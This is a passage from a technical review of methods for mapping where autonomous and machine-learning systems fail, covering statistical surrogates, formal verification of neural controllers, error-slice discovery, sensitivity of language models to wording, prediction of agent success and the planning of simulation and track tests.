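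Splitting also weakens the guarantee for regions labelled safe. For example, a region might have a 10% failure rate, 50 held-back tests and a surrogate that predicts a comfortable pass throughout. At the 5% level, the algorithm labels the region safe if at most one of the tests fails, which happens about 3% of the time. An algorithm that examines hundreds of regions will probably make a few such mistakes. In Tu and colleagues' five-parameter comparison, 23.8% of the scenarios that a conformal method labelled as passes were failures, about four times GUARD's share.

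### How accurate does perception have to be?

*Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) maps the errors that a system can tolerate, so that designers know how good its perception must be. In the first example, a controller keeps a pendulum upright using camera-based estimates of its angle and speed. The map's two parameters are the typical errors in those estimates, and a pair of values is safe if the pendulum has less than a 10% chance of tipping past 45°. The researchers built a reference map by running 10,000 simulations for each of 441 pairs, or 4.41 million in total.

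In one method, the tester starts by treating every failure probability for a setting as equally likely and updates this belief after each run. The tester accepts the setting once they are 95% sure that its failure probability is below 10%, which takes 28 passes if there are no failures. To save runs, the method also counts a pass at one setting as a fraction of a pass at neighbouring settings. If that fraction is 0.9, 32 passes at one setting are enough to accept an untested neighbour.

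This saved a lot of computing. The method identified most of the safe settings after 500 simulations, and after 2,000 it had wrongly accepted only two. In a test on a camera-based system for avoiding other aircraft, with detection range, detection probability and field of view as parameters, it met its target that at least 95% of accepted settings be safe.

Katz and colleagues warn that sharing results between neighbouring settings can be misleading if the settings aren't similar. They therefore estimate a separate length scale at each setting by checking whether its results agree with those nearby. A setting with no runs has no results to check, so its length scale stays at the starting assumption. That assumption is reasonable for these problems, since the risk of a collision should fall fairly steadily as detection improves. It would be harder to defend for time of day and cloud cover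 in TaxiNet.

### Proving a property for every input

*Formal verification* covers every point in a region at once. For example, a tiny network might have one input x, between 0 and 1, and two units. The first unit outputs x + 0.2, the second outputs x, and the network outputs the first minus the second. A tester who doesn't know that the output is always 0.2 wants to prove that it is always positive.

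The simplest method tracks the range of each unit. The first lies between 0.2 and 1.2 and the second between 0 and 1, so their difference must lie between −0.8 and 1.2. This range is correct but too wide for the proof, because it allows the first unit to be at its lowest while the second is at its highest. If the tester divides the input range into six equal pieces and repeats the calculation on each, the lower limit on the difference is about 0.03 in every piece, which completes the proof.

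She could also keep the formulas instead of the ranges, since (x + 0.2) − x simplifies to 0.2. The verifier α,β-CROWN does something similar for large numbers of units, according to the tool descriptions in Ladner and colleagues. It bounds each unit above and below by linear functions of the inputs. Loose bounds can leave a true property unproved, but they can't prove a false one if the calculation is sound.

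Verification is difficult because there are so many cases. A typical unit is either active or outputs zero, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of unit states. Verifiers can usually rule out most of them without checking each one, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network.

*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from an input that the network handles correctly and uses exact optimisation to find the nearest input that the network gets wrong. Every input closer than that is proved safe. These inputs form a ball around the starting point, and a collection of such balls can map a large safe region. If the toy surface were the output of a network, a passing test at a distance of 0.2 from the hole's centre would clear a disc of radius 0.15, whereas the argument from the steepest slope cleared a radius of only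 0.035.

### Following the whole loop

A controller's output changes the situation it faces next, so proving something about a single output is rarely enough. *Reachability analysis* covers the whole loop by starting with a set of possible states and calculating every command the network could give in them, then every state the vehicle could be in one step later. It repeats this for each later step. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, every run from the starting set is safe over the steps analysed.

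Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, applied it to ACAS Xu, which determines when an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid another. The version they studied stores the system's rules in 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden units. Every two seconds, one network selects a left turn, a right turn or no action, which determines the network used next.

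Different states in the same set can lead to different commands, so the number of sets grows at every step. The researchers kept each set paired with the command that had produced it instead of combining every set with every command. In their ten-step example, this pairing reduced the number of sets from 781,250 to 512.

They analysed ten encounters, including a head-on approach and two in which one aircraft catches up with the other. The starting position could vary by 5,000 ft either way in one direction and 200 ft in the other. Two tools proved that the aircraft never came within 500 ft of each other. One took an average of 172 seconds per encounter and the other about 39 hours. In seven of the ten encounters, an earlier method had proved safety for only 75% of the starting area. The remaining quarter was also safe, but that method's bounds were too loose to prove it.

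No number of simulations could establish as much about those starting areas. But the proofs involve only 5 of the 45 networks, and they assume that both aircraft are at the same altitude and that the intruder flies straight. The researchers did not intend the ten encounters to cover the whole operating space.

In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) describe a friendly competition in which five tools attempted 12 closed-loop benchmarks. One tool, CORA, attempted 23 problems. It proved 14 safe or successful, found violations in 7, and could not settle 2. In one of the unsettled problems, a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, the simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated set of possible states kept growing until it was useless.

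Most of the problems took CORA under ten seconds, partly because the starting sets are small. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car's speed starts between 30 and 30.2 m/s and the speed of the car ahead between 32 and 32.2 m/s. CORA took three seconds on this benchmark. Covering both speeds from 0 to 40 m/s would take 40,000 starting sets of this size, or about 34 hours if each took as long. That is practical for two parameters, but the number of sets multiplies with each added parameter, so covering ten this way would be impractical.

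Some training methods can make a controller easier to verify. CORA took 423 seconds to verify a robot's navigation controller after standard training, but 2 seconds to verify one trained to withstand small changes in its inputs.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a closed loop relies on a model of everything outside the network, and a different model can change the result. Another of the competition's benchmarks is a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. For aircraft starting at a vertical speed of −22.5 ft/s, CORA proved there would be no near-collision if the pilot always responded with a medium acceleration. It found a near-collision if the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closest together. Both results are correct, and which one applies depends on how real pilots behave.

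Systems that rely on cameras are harder to verify. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that perception networks can have billions of parameters, which makes most realistic ones too large to verify formally. Nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a runway, or describe exactly how light, weather and lens combine to produce an image.

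Some researchers therefore leave the perception network out of the proof and replace it with a *perception contract*, a limit on the error in its estimates. For a taxiing aircraft, the contract might be that the estimated distance from the centreline is within half a metre of the true distance. An engineer proves that the aircraft stays on the runway whenever the contract holds, then uses labelled images to check how often it holds. If the contract often fails, the engineer can narrow the permitted conditions and try again. Mitra and colleagues describe a study that used this approach to find safe ranges of lighting and sun angle for automated landing.

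The check on the images is statistical, so the conclusion about the aircraft is too. Suppose the contract holds for 99% of images. If errors are independent, a run that uses 30 images has a 26% chance of breaking the contract at least once. A violation may not cause an accident, but the proof no longer applies to that run. Some verification tools make a similar compromise for large networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that the tool NNV includes a method based on conformal prediction, which scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

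A proof about a network may also fail to hold when the network runs, because verifiers treat numbers as exact while computers round them. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their answers on particular hardware or software. Every verifier they tested gave guarantees that could fail when the network ran.

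These were deliberate traps, and in an ordinary network rounding should matter mainly where the output is close to the limit. Such close cases have caused confusion in verification competitions. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a problem's rules by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 organisers no longer allow any tolerance on the inputs, but a counterexample extremely close to the limit may still be valid on one computer and invalid on another. Engineers can reduce the problem by requiring a safety margin larger than any plausible rounding error, or by fixing the order of the calculations.

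### Comparing the three grounds

| Ground | What the tester assumes | What follows for an untested scenario | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Performance changes no faster than the model allows | A predicted score with a margin of error | A hole is narrower than the length scale |
| Statistical guarantee | New scenarios come from the same distribution as the tests | A limit on how often predictions are wrong on average | Failures cluster within the allowed error, or conditions change |
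| Proof | The models of the network and its surroundings are correct | The property holds throughout the region | The real system differs from the model, or the calculation is too large |

The Gaussian process and the conformal method both predicted a pass at the centre of the hole in the toy example, where the car actually fails. A sound verifier could not have proved a pass there, so it would have either found the failure or left the region unknown. Proof is therefore the strongest of the three methods when it is available, but so far that has mainly been for small networks with a few well-defined inputs.

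The methods also differ in how their mistakes are discovered. If a Gaussian process has too long a length scale, its predictions remain overconfident in a failure region until a test happens to land there. If operating conditions drift away from the tested distribution, a conformal method starts to make too many errors, which anyone still recording outcomes can notice. An error in the model behind a proof can't be found by checking the proof, only by measuring the real system.

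Chandra Shekar and colleagues made such measurements by performing two J-turns in a real car. It turned through 179.3° and 170.7°, as they expected from the simulation. But the simulated car had reached sideways accelerations of up to about 4.9 g, more than any tyre can manage on asphalt, and its body had rolled only about a tenth as far as the real one. They suspect that the simulated suspension was too stiff. Both the simulated and the real data were needed to reveal the fault.

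## What if the operating space is made of images, language or open-ended tasks?

The maps so far have used parameters such as speed or the time of day, which an engineer can set one at a time. A tester of an image classifier or a chatbot starts with a collection of photographs or questions instead of a list of parameters. To map them, she needs *coordinates*, numbers that place two inputs close together if the system is likely to treat them alike.

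### Why pixels and words make poor coordinates

The obvious coordinates of an image are the brightness values of its pixels. Suppose a camera produces a strip of 100 pixels, and every real image shows a lamp as one white pixel on a black background. The network under test fails when the lamp is at any position from 41 to 50.

If the coordinate is the lamp's position, the failure region is a single interval covering 10% of the operating space, and 29 random tests have a 95% chance of hitting it. In pixel coordinates, any two of these images differ in exactly two pixels, so the image with the lamp at 45 is as far from the one at 46 as from the one at 90. The failure region becomes ten isolated points, and a Gaussian process that measured distance in pixels would predict the same score for every untested image, however many tests the tester ran.

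Realistic images also occupy almost none of pixel space. There are about 10³⁰ ways to colour the strip black and white, and the camera can produce only 100 of them. The point halfway between two real images has two grey pixels, which no lamp would produce. Real objects cover many pixels, so an object still overlaps its old position after a small movement, but the problem returns once it moves by more than its own width. When He and colleagues mapped the effect of dirt on a lens, they avoided this problem by using the position of the dark square as their coordinates.

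Text has the same problem. "Half an hour" and "30 minutes" share few characters, while "the dose is safe" and "the dose is unsafe" differ by only two letters.

### Naming the conditions

One solution is to describe each image by conditions people can name, such as rain, fog and blur, and to vary their strength. Otte, Yang and Oswan (2024), in *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition*, did this with a network that marks railway tracks in pictures taken from the front of a train. They scored the network by dividing the area marked as track in both its output and the correct answer by the area marked in either, so a perfect score is 1.

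The researchers had 12 kinds of alteration and first limited each one's settings so that changing any single setting lowered the average score by only about 1%. A search algorithm then chose six alterations, their order and their strengths to lower the score as much as possible. There are 665,280 ways to choose and order six alterations out of 12, even before setting their strengths, so the researchers could not test a full grid. They sorted 8,500 images into 30 groups and ran a separate 5,000-step search on each.

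Alterations that were almost harmless alone could do great damage together. The score fell by 0.65 on night scenes and tunnels, by 0.42 on city streets, and by 0.08 on yellow fields. Part of the difference may arise because the limits were averages over all images, so a setting that was harmless on most of them could have been harsh on dark ones. The search looked for the worst combination in each group, so the results do not show how large the failure regions are.

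This approach can reveal only failures that depend on a condition somebody thought of. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid raise the deeper objection that engineers describe an operating domain in human terms, such as road layouts, weather and types of road user, but a network processes arrays of numbers and may divide the world quite differently. In one of their examples, a widely used object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. A human would see an ordinary pedestrian, and a list of road users might well not include a separate entry for someone pushing a bicycle.

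Ryan and McDermid therefore warn against assuming that fog or rain, which are hard for people, must be hard for a network. The railway results fit this warning, since the search used blur in all 30 groups but fog in only three. Ryan and McDermid propose examining the network to find the domain where it actually works, then describing that domain in terms safety engineers can use. They are unsure whether this is feasible, and the domain could change each time the network is retrained.

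### Taking coordinates from a generative model

A generative model can learn coordinates from examples. A *variational autoencoder*, for instance, has one network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and another that rebuilds the image from the list. The space of possible lists is called the *latent space*. For the lamp images, one number would be enough, and it would correspond to the lamp's position.

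Byun (2022), in *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems*, used a latent space as a model of the operating domain. He divided it into cells and measured coverage as the share of cells the tests reached. Other coverage measures for neural networks count the internal units that the tests activate, so retraining the network invalidates their results. Byun's measure depends only on the images, and he found it about as effective as those measures while using far fewer resources.

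Testers can also generate new images from points in the latent space. To find a classifier's boundary between 3s and 8s, a tester can take the latent codes of a 3 and an 8 that the classifier labels correctly and generate an image from the point halfway between them. She then keeps the half of the line between the codes on which the classifier's answer changes, and repeats the process. Ten halvings locate the change to within a thousandth of the original distance. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) compared mixing codes in this way with a more random method on images of digits, clothing and everyday objects. Mixing revealed more faults, and its images were more varied and more often valid.

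Changing pixels directly tends to produce less realistic tests. According to *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a pixel-level change large enough to alter the classification often alters the image's meaning too. The compressed space of test scenarios that Humeniuk and Khomh searched was also a latent space.

A generator learns from a data set and seldom produces anything the data set lacks. If its training images show only dry roads, no point in the latent space may correspond to snow, and a tester could cover every cell without finding that the system fails in snow. The correct answer can also be unclear. An image halfway between a 3 and an 8 may be neither, and then a change in the system's answer there isn't a failure.

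### Finding groups of failures automatically

Instead of generating images, testers can look for patterns in the failures they already have. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an *error slice* as a group of inputs whose average error exceeds the overall average by a set amount, and which is coherent enough for a person to interpret. A typical search for error slices has four steps:

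1. Run the system on labelled images that it did not see in training, since it will have learned to get nearly all of its training images right.
2. Use another network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, that is similar for similar images.
3. Group nearby embeddings together, and look for groups with high error.
4. Look at the images in each such group and work out what they have in common.

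The fourth step can depend on how much of the picture a person sees. *VISLIX* (2025), which looks for error slices in object detection, includes the surroundings of each object in its embeddings. In one case, a wider view showed that some troublesome barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar.

Otte and colleagues formed their 30 groups of railway images in much the same way. Their descriptions of six groups mention a windscreen wiper. The worst combination of alterations lowered the score by 0.46 on images with a wiper and brown soil, but by only 0.08 on images with a wiper and grass. A tester who had used "wiper in view" as a single condition would have averaged over these groups and missed the difference.

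Groups can also look bad by chance. If a system has an error rate of 10% everywhere and a program examines 1,000 separate groups of 20 images, about 43 groups will show an error rate of at least 25%. *GH-ESD* (2025) grades how strongly each image fits a description, such as "partly hidden", and checks whether errors rise with the grade. It avoids strictly dividing images into members and non-members because groups formed that way are sensitive to noise.

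Researchers often evaluate these methods on data with known error slices. One measure in *CB-SLICE* (2026) takes the ten images that a method places most confidently in a slice and calculates the fraction that belong to the known slice, so seven out of ten gives 0.7. A method can score 1 by finding only ten images from a slice of thousands, so *CB-SLICE* also measures how much of the slice the method recovered.

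Methods that rely on groups are poorly suited to finding tiny failure regions. If a region contains one image in 10,000, a test set of 10,000 images will include about one example of it, and the grouping algorithm in *VISLIX* excludes isolated failures as noise. One method in Byun's thesis instead ranks test images by signals from the network, such as its uncertainty. In one result, the top 20% of images contained 80% of the failures. This kind of ranking can pick out an isolated failure, but not if the network is confident in its wrong answer.

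### The same question in different words

A language model's input is a piece of text, and the same question can be worded in many ways. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, tested how much the wording matters. They took 500 problems from each of three sets, two of mathematics and one of general knowledge, and had one language model reword each problem in many ways. A second model discarded any rewording that changed the correct answer, leaving an average of about 20 per problem. Eight models then answered all the versions, and another model marked the answers.

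Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. The gap between these two scores, averaged over all models and problem sets, was 74.7 percentage points.

The worst case is a demanding measure, because a model with a 95% chance of answering each of 20 rewordings correctly, independently of the others, would get all 20 right for only 36% of problems. So a model can be right most of the time and still have a failure close to most of the problems it can solve, which is the Swiss-cheese pattern again. Testers can easily miss these failures. A single random rewording revealed only 30% of the problems on which a model's result could change, while five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%.

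Faulty rewordings may have caused some of the failures. Turning a problem into a series of smaller questions did the most harm, making 48.9% of correct answers wrong, compared with 11.7% for adding blank space. The published extract from one such rewording contains questions about the thickness of some books but none of the measurements, and Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information. If the full version also left out the measurements, Phi-4 was right. Thakur and colleagues showed that the results changed little when other language models wrote, checked and marked the problems, but they had no people check the problems.

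*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid marking. The study used 12 templates that changed the instructions and answer format but not the question. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under an automatic rule that compared the probabilities of the answer options. When a language model judged the answers by their meaning, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005.

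This does not explain away the results of Thakur and colleagues, who also used a language model as the judge. Hua and colleagues also had people mark Gemma-2's answers to a sample of 50 science questions under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 86% of the questions. Across six question sets, the share was 73%. Accuracy barely changed between templates because gains on some questions largely cancelled losses on others. A tester can therefore mostly ignore the template when measuring average accuracy, but not when trying to find out which questions will fail.

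Wording also matters for tasks with no single right answer. In *AlienBench* (2026), models had to describe a creature from another planet, and judges scored how far it departed from familiar life. Mistral Large 4's average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six wordings of the request. Each average came from about ten responses, so chance may account for part of the range.

### Measuring what a task demands

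Rewording a question tests variants of that one question. To compare a legal question with a chemistry problem, a tester needs coordinates that apply to both. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built ADeLe, a set of 18 such scales, each starting at 0 for no demand and rising to 5 or more. Eleven measure the demand for abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and five measure the demand for knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person.

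OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with a five-person panel's. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more on any other scale than on that one. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

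A model's ability is more stable than its average score when the mix of questions changes. Llama got 62% of the natural-science questions right. If the test had contained 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, its average would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. *ADeLe*, Microsoft's article about the project, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a more demanding one.

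Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model for each language model to predict its success on single questions, using the 18 demands and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. They compared it with a fine-tuned language model that took the question as input and a statistical model that used embeddings of the question's words. The table gives the *AUROC*, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

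| Questions to predict | Demand scales | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the demand scales only matched the fine-tuned model. They had a small advantage on new tasks and a larger one on new benchmarks, where the word embeddings did no better than guessing. The probabilities predicted from the demand scales were also more accurate. On new benchmarks, they differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

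Predictions for the strongest models can be much less reliable than the averages suggest. For o1, an early reasoning model and the most accurate of the 15, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. The researchers attribute part of o1's drop to a shortage of questions hard enough to make it fail. Current models are far stronger, so the same questions would reveal even less about where they fail. Microsoft's article gives a prediction accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B on new tasks. The closest figures in the 2025 paper are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87, which are not accuracies and apply to familiar tasks.

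Eighteen scales with six levels each make about 10¹⁴ cells, so the questions cover at most one cell in six billion. The predictor also gives the same prediction for any two questions with the same ratings. Moving an arithmetic problem about apples from a shop to a farmers' market hardly changes its demands, yet this change made a model fail in one of Thakur and colleagues' examples. Demand scales can therefore show broad trends in performance, but not the small holes that rewording reveals.

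### Predicting whether agents will succeed

An *agent* is a language model with tools that let it act over many steps, for instance to repair a program. Each attempt can be expensive, so researchers have tried to predict the outcome in advance. They often use a model from educational testing:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted this model to 250 computer-security tasks and estimated that 66 of them were too hard for even the strongest agent to solve more than half the time.

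*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) predicted the difficulty of programming tasks from their descriptions, the existing code, the tests and a correct solution. The simple baseline used only an average success rate for the agent or its language model. The ceiling in the table comes from a model that was given all the results beforehand.

| Tasks to predict | Average success rate | Task features | Ceiling |
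|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| SWE-bench Pro, an unseen benchmark | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| GSO, an unseen benchmark | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Someone who gives an agent a new job won't have the solution. With only the problem statement, the score for new tasks in SWE-bench Verified fell to 0.79. For new tasks in GSO, a set of hard problems about making programs faster, it was 0.71, no better than the baseline of using the average success rate (0.72).

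*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) studied 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and found that treating every task as equally difficult still scored 0.715. This is above 0.5 because the predictions cover many agents, and strong agents succeed more often whatever the task. Krsteski and Meyer preferred to measure how well a method ranks tasks within a benchmark, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Their best method reached 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.225 on unseen benchmarks. Some tasks were much harder than predicted because the tasks themselves were faulty, so an apparent hole in an agent's performance may come from a flawed test.

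The formula cannot represent a Swiss-cheese pattern of failures, because it ranks all tasks on a single scale of difficulty and assumes that an agent's chance of success falls steadily as difficulty rises. Under that assumption, a strong agent's failure on an easy task can only be bad luck.

That matters for adaptive tests, which use the formula to choose the next task. Ge and colleagues picked tasks that the agent seemed to have an even chance of solving, because those give the most information about its ability. This works well for placing an agent on the line, but the test includes few easy tasks, where an unexpected failure would matter most. *EvalTree* (2025) looks for weak areas instead. It sorts a benchmark's questions into a tree of capabilities, from broad to narrow, and reports the branches where a model does significantly worse. It can find only weaknesses that the benchmark's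 questions cover.

### Is there an operating envelope to map?

A taxiing system operates on a runway in a certain range of weather, but people can ask a chatbot for anything. One could object that mapping failures is misplaced effort for a general-purpose model, because it has no fixed operating envelope. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) accept much of this objection in the supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper. They write that no fixed benchmark can represent all the uses of a language model, and that nobody can test it on every possible task, so they measure abilities that many tasks share.

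The objection holds for guarantees. The statistical methods in the previous section need new scenarios to come from the same distribution as the tests, and no one knows the distribution of everything that people will ask. If the operating space has no agreed limits, no one can say what share of it a set of questions covers either. The objection is weaker for a model with a particular job. A company that uses a model to answer questions about train tickets can say what the model should handle, although customers will still find new ways to ask.

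A partial map predicts success better than a single average, which gives every question the same chance of success and so cannot separate likely successes from likely failures. A fairer comparison is with a separate average for each benchmark, which raised the score from 0.715 to 0.806 in Krsteski and Meyer's data. A new kind of task has no such average, but the demand scales still reached 0.75 on such tasks.

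Suppose a model fails on 20% of tasks, and its users hand the fifth with the highest predicted risk to a person. If the predicted risks of successes and failures follow two bell curves of the same width, a score of 0.75 means the users catch about 45% of the failures, compared with 20% if they chose tasks at random. The failure rate on the remaining tasks drops from 20% to about 14%. That is a useful improvement, but the users still miss more than half of the failures, the ones with the lowest predicted risk.

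## How are performance maps used in test programmes and in operation?

Even a partial map can save testers a lot of work in live tests, which are slow and expensive. At a test site near San Francisco, eight people spent half a day preparing a single traffic situation and another half day on about 25 runs. A simulator can run thousands of scenarios for the same money, so testers usually build the map in simulation and use it to choose which scenarios to test with a real vehicle.

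### Choosing the live tests

Those eight people were working on *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), whose lead author also led the TaxiNet study. It tested an ordinary car running Apollo, a self-driving program that uses neural networks to detect obstacles. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy started across the road, paused and went on. Each scenario had three parameters: how long the dummy waited before starting, how far it moved before pausing, and how long it paused. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the dummy.

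The researchers built a digital copy of the site and simulated 1,294 scenarios, of which 2% were unsafe. They then chose seven to run on the track. Two came from the main cluster of failures, three had passed but lay close to failures, and two were surrounded only by passes.

| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
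| Safe, with only passes nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. If the simulator results had not predicted the track results at all, the chance of at least five of the six unsafe runs falling in the top row would have been less than 1%, assuming independent runs. Choosing scenarios at random would have found far fewer failures. At a failure rate of 2%, 23 random runs have only a 37% chance of including any.

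The bottom row is weaker evidence, since five passes are compatible with a failure probability as high as 45%. The simulator had also produced unsafe runs at long waiting times, but the track equipment could not easily reproduce them, so the researchers did not test that part of the map on the track.

Scenarios next to a boundary make good live tests because a small error in the map can make its predictions for them wrong. A test far from any boundary will usually agree with the map even if the boundary is somewhat misplaced. Mullins and colleagues designed RAPT to give test ranges a ranked list of scenarios near boundaries, and they installed it at a US Navy test centre in Keyport, Washington. But their 2017 article reports no results from live tests.

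The chosen scenarios should not be too close to the boundary. On the toy square, with the sun at 15°, the upper edge of the hole is at 47.5 km/h. If the test team can hold the car's speed only to within 1 km/h, tests at 47.4 and 47.6 km/h are effectively the same test. Tests at 46 and 49 km/h stay on opposite sides of the edge, so a pass at 46 or a failure at 49 would be evidence against the map.

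Boundary tests can correct the edge of a hole already on the map, but they are a poor way to find one the simulator lacks. Random live tests are not much better when there are so few of them. If the real car had a hole the size of the toy one and the simulated car did not, 23 random track runs would have a 17% chance of hitting it.

### When the simulator and the track disagree

The unsafe run in the middle row of the table was a surprise. In simulation the car had stayed at least 5.85 m from the pedestrian, but on the first track run it came within 1.94 m. The next two runs of the same scenario were safe.

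Several explanations are possible, and they have different consequences for the map. The car may behave differently from run to run, in which case the map should show a probability of failure there instead of a pass. Or the team may have run a slightly different scenario from the one they intended, because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. In that case the map may be correct, and the tester should move the result to the point the team actually tested. If the simulator is wrong, the same error may affect many other scenarios, including ones that nobody will run on a track.

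To tell these apart, Fremont and colleagues worked out the parameter values that had actually occurred in several track runs, then simulated each run five more times with those values. They compared the car's paths using the *Skorokhod distance*, which measures the worst mismatch between two timed paths in metres or seconds. The average distance between the real path and the simulated ones was 5 to 11, while the five simulations differed from each other by only 1 to 4, so neither chance nor wrong parameter values could explain the whole gap. The simulated car turned more sharply, for instance, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. They concluded that the simulator was good enough to suggest track tests but not to support guarantees about the real car.

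Simulation and track tests can also produce the same result for different reasons. One scenario was unsafe in simulation and in two track runs. In one run, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, and in the other it kept switching between yielding and overtaking. On a map that records only passes and failures, both runs would count as confirming the simulation, even if the simulated car had failed for another reason.

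### Combining cheap and costly tests

Most test programmes have more than two levels of realism, such as a crude simulator, a detailed one, real hardware connected to a simulated world, and a track. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that in US defence programmes, different organisations run these tests with different aims, which makes the results hard to combine.

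One common statistical approach, *multi-fidelity modelling*, treats the costly score as the cheap score plus a correction:

f_costly(x) = f_cheap(x) + δ(x)

The tester maps f_cheap with thousands of runs and estimates δ from a few scenarios run both ways. Suppose a crude simulator ignores tyre slip and therefore overstates the braking car's final gap by an amount that rises linearly from 0.2 m at 10 km/h to 1.2 m at 60 km/h. The gap itself may depend on speed, distance and sunlight in a complicated way, but the correction is linear in speed, so half a dozen paired tests would be enough to estimate it.

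The approach doesn't help when the fast simulator omits the cause of the failure. If glare causes the toy hole and the simulator doesn't model glare, the simulator's performance surface is flat and the correction contains the entire hole. Finding the hole then takes as many slow tests as it would without the fast simulator. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues had a milder form of this problem in their driving study, where some braking tests passed in the fast simulator but failed in the slow one.

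Searches for failures can also use several simulators of different fidelity. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes an adversary that learns to cause failures across them. The demonstration used a simple grid world, where the adversary tried to intercept the system under test, so it is only weak evidence about realistic vehicles.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) suggests combining live tests with a series of increasingly detailed simulations, each used to check the simplifications in the one before it. The most faithful simulations run the system's actual software in real time, which the government can do only if it has bought the rights to that software. Simulation is harder for learned systems because they may react to details of a scene that the simulator's designers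 left out as irrelevant. The guidebook also acknowledges that existing methods cannot validate a simulation in parts of the operating space where there is no live data and the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear.

### The two defence guidebooks of 2025

The department issued that guidebook in February 2025 and a companion on autonomous systems in September. Both are advice for government test teams. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets formal policy on operational testing, the stage at which the military tries a system in realistic conditions.

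The department's AI guidebook states that comprehensive testing requires testers to describe the performance envelope, interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond them. It says such testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because machine learning has no underlying theory to support those steps. It also describes the Swiss-cheese problem, though not by name, where the boundaries of acceptable performance may "occur intermittently throughout the parameter space of interest".

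Standard experimental designs assume a smooth response between test points, so they tend to make a learned system look more predictable than it is. The department therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Designed experiments may be adequate for the average, but finding the worst cases requires a search in which each result guides the next test. The department also recognises that decision-makers need conclusions about untested conditions, and even untested versions of the system. It proposes gathering more kinds of evidence and building an argument from them, but the test team must still judge when the argument is good enough.

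In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense defines coverage as "the spectrum of input conditions under which the system is understood". It equates this with the conditions and combinations of conditions in which the system should perform. It calls that set the state space in simulation and the performance envelope in the real world. The AI guidebook uses "performance envelope" slightly more broadly, to cover both the conditions and how well the system performs. For artillery, the envelope might include the required precision along with the minimum and maximum range.

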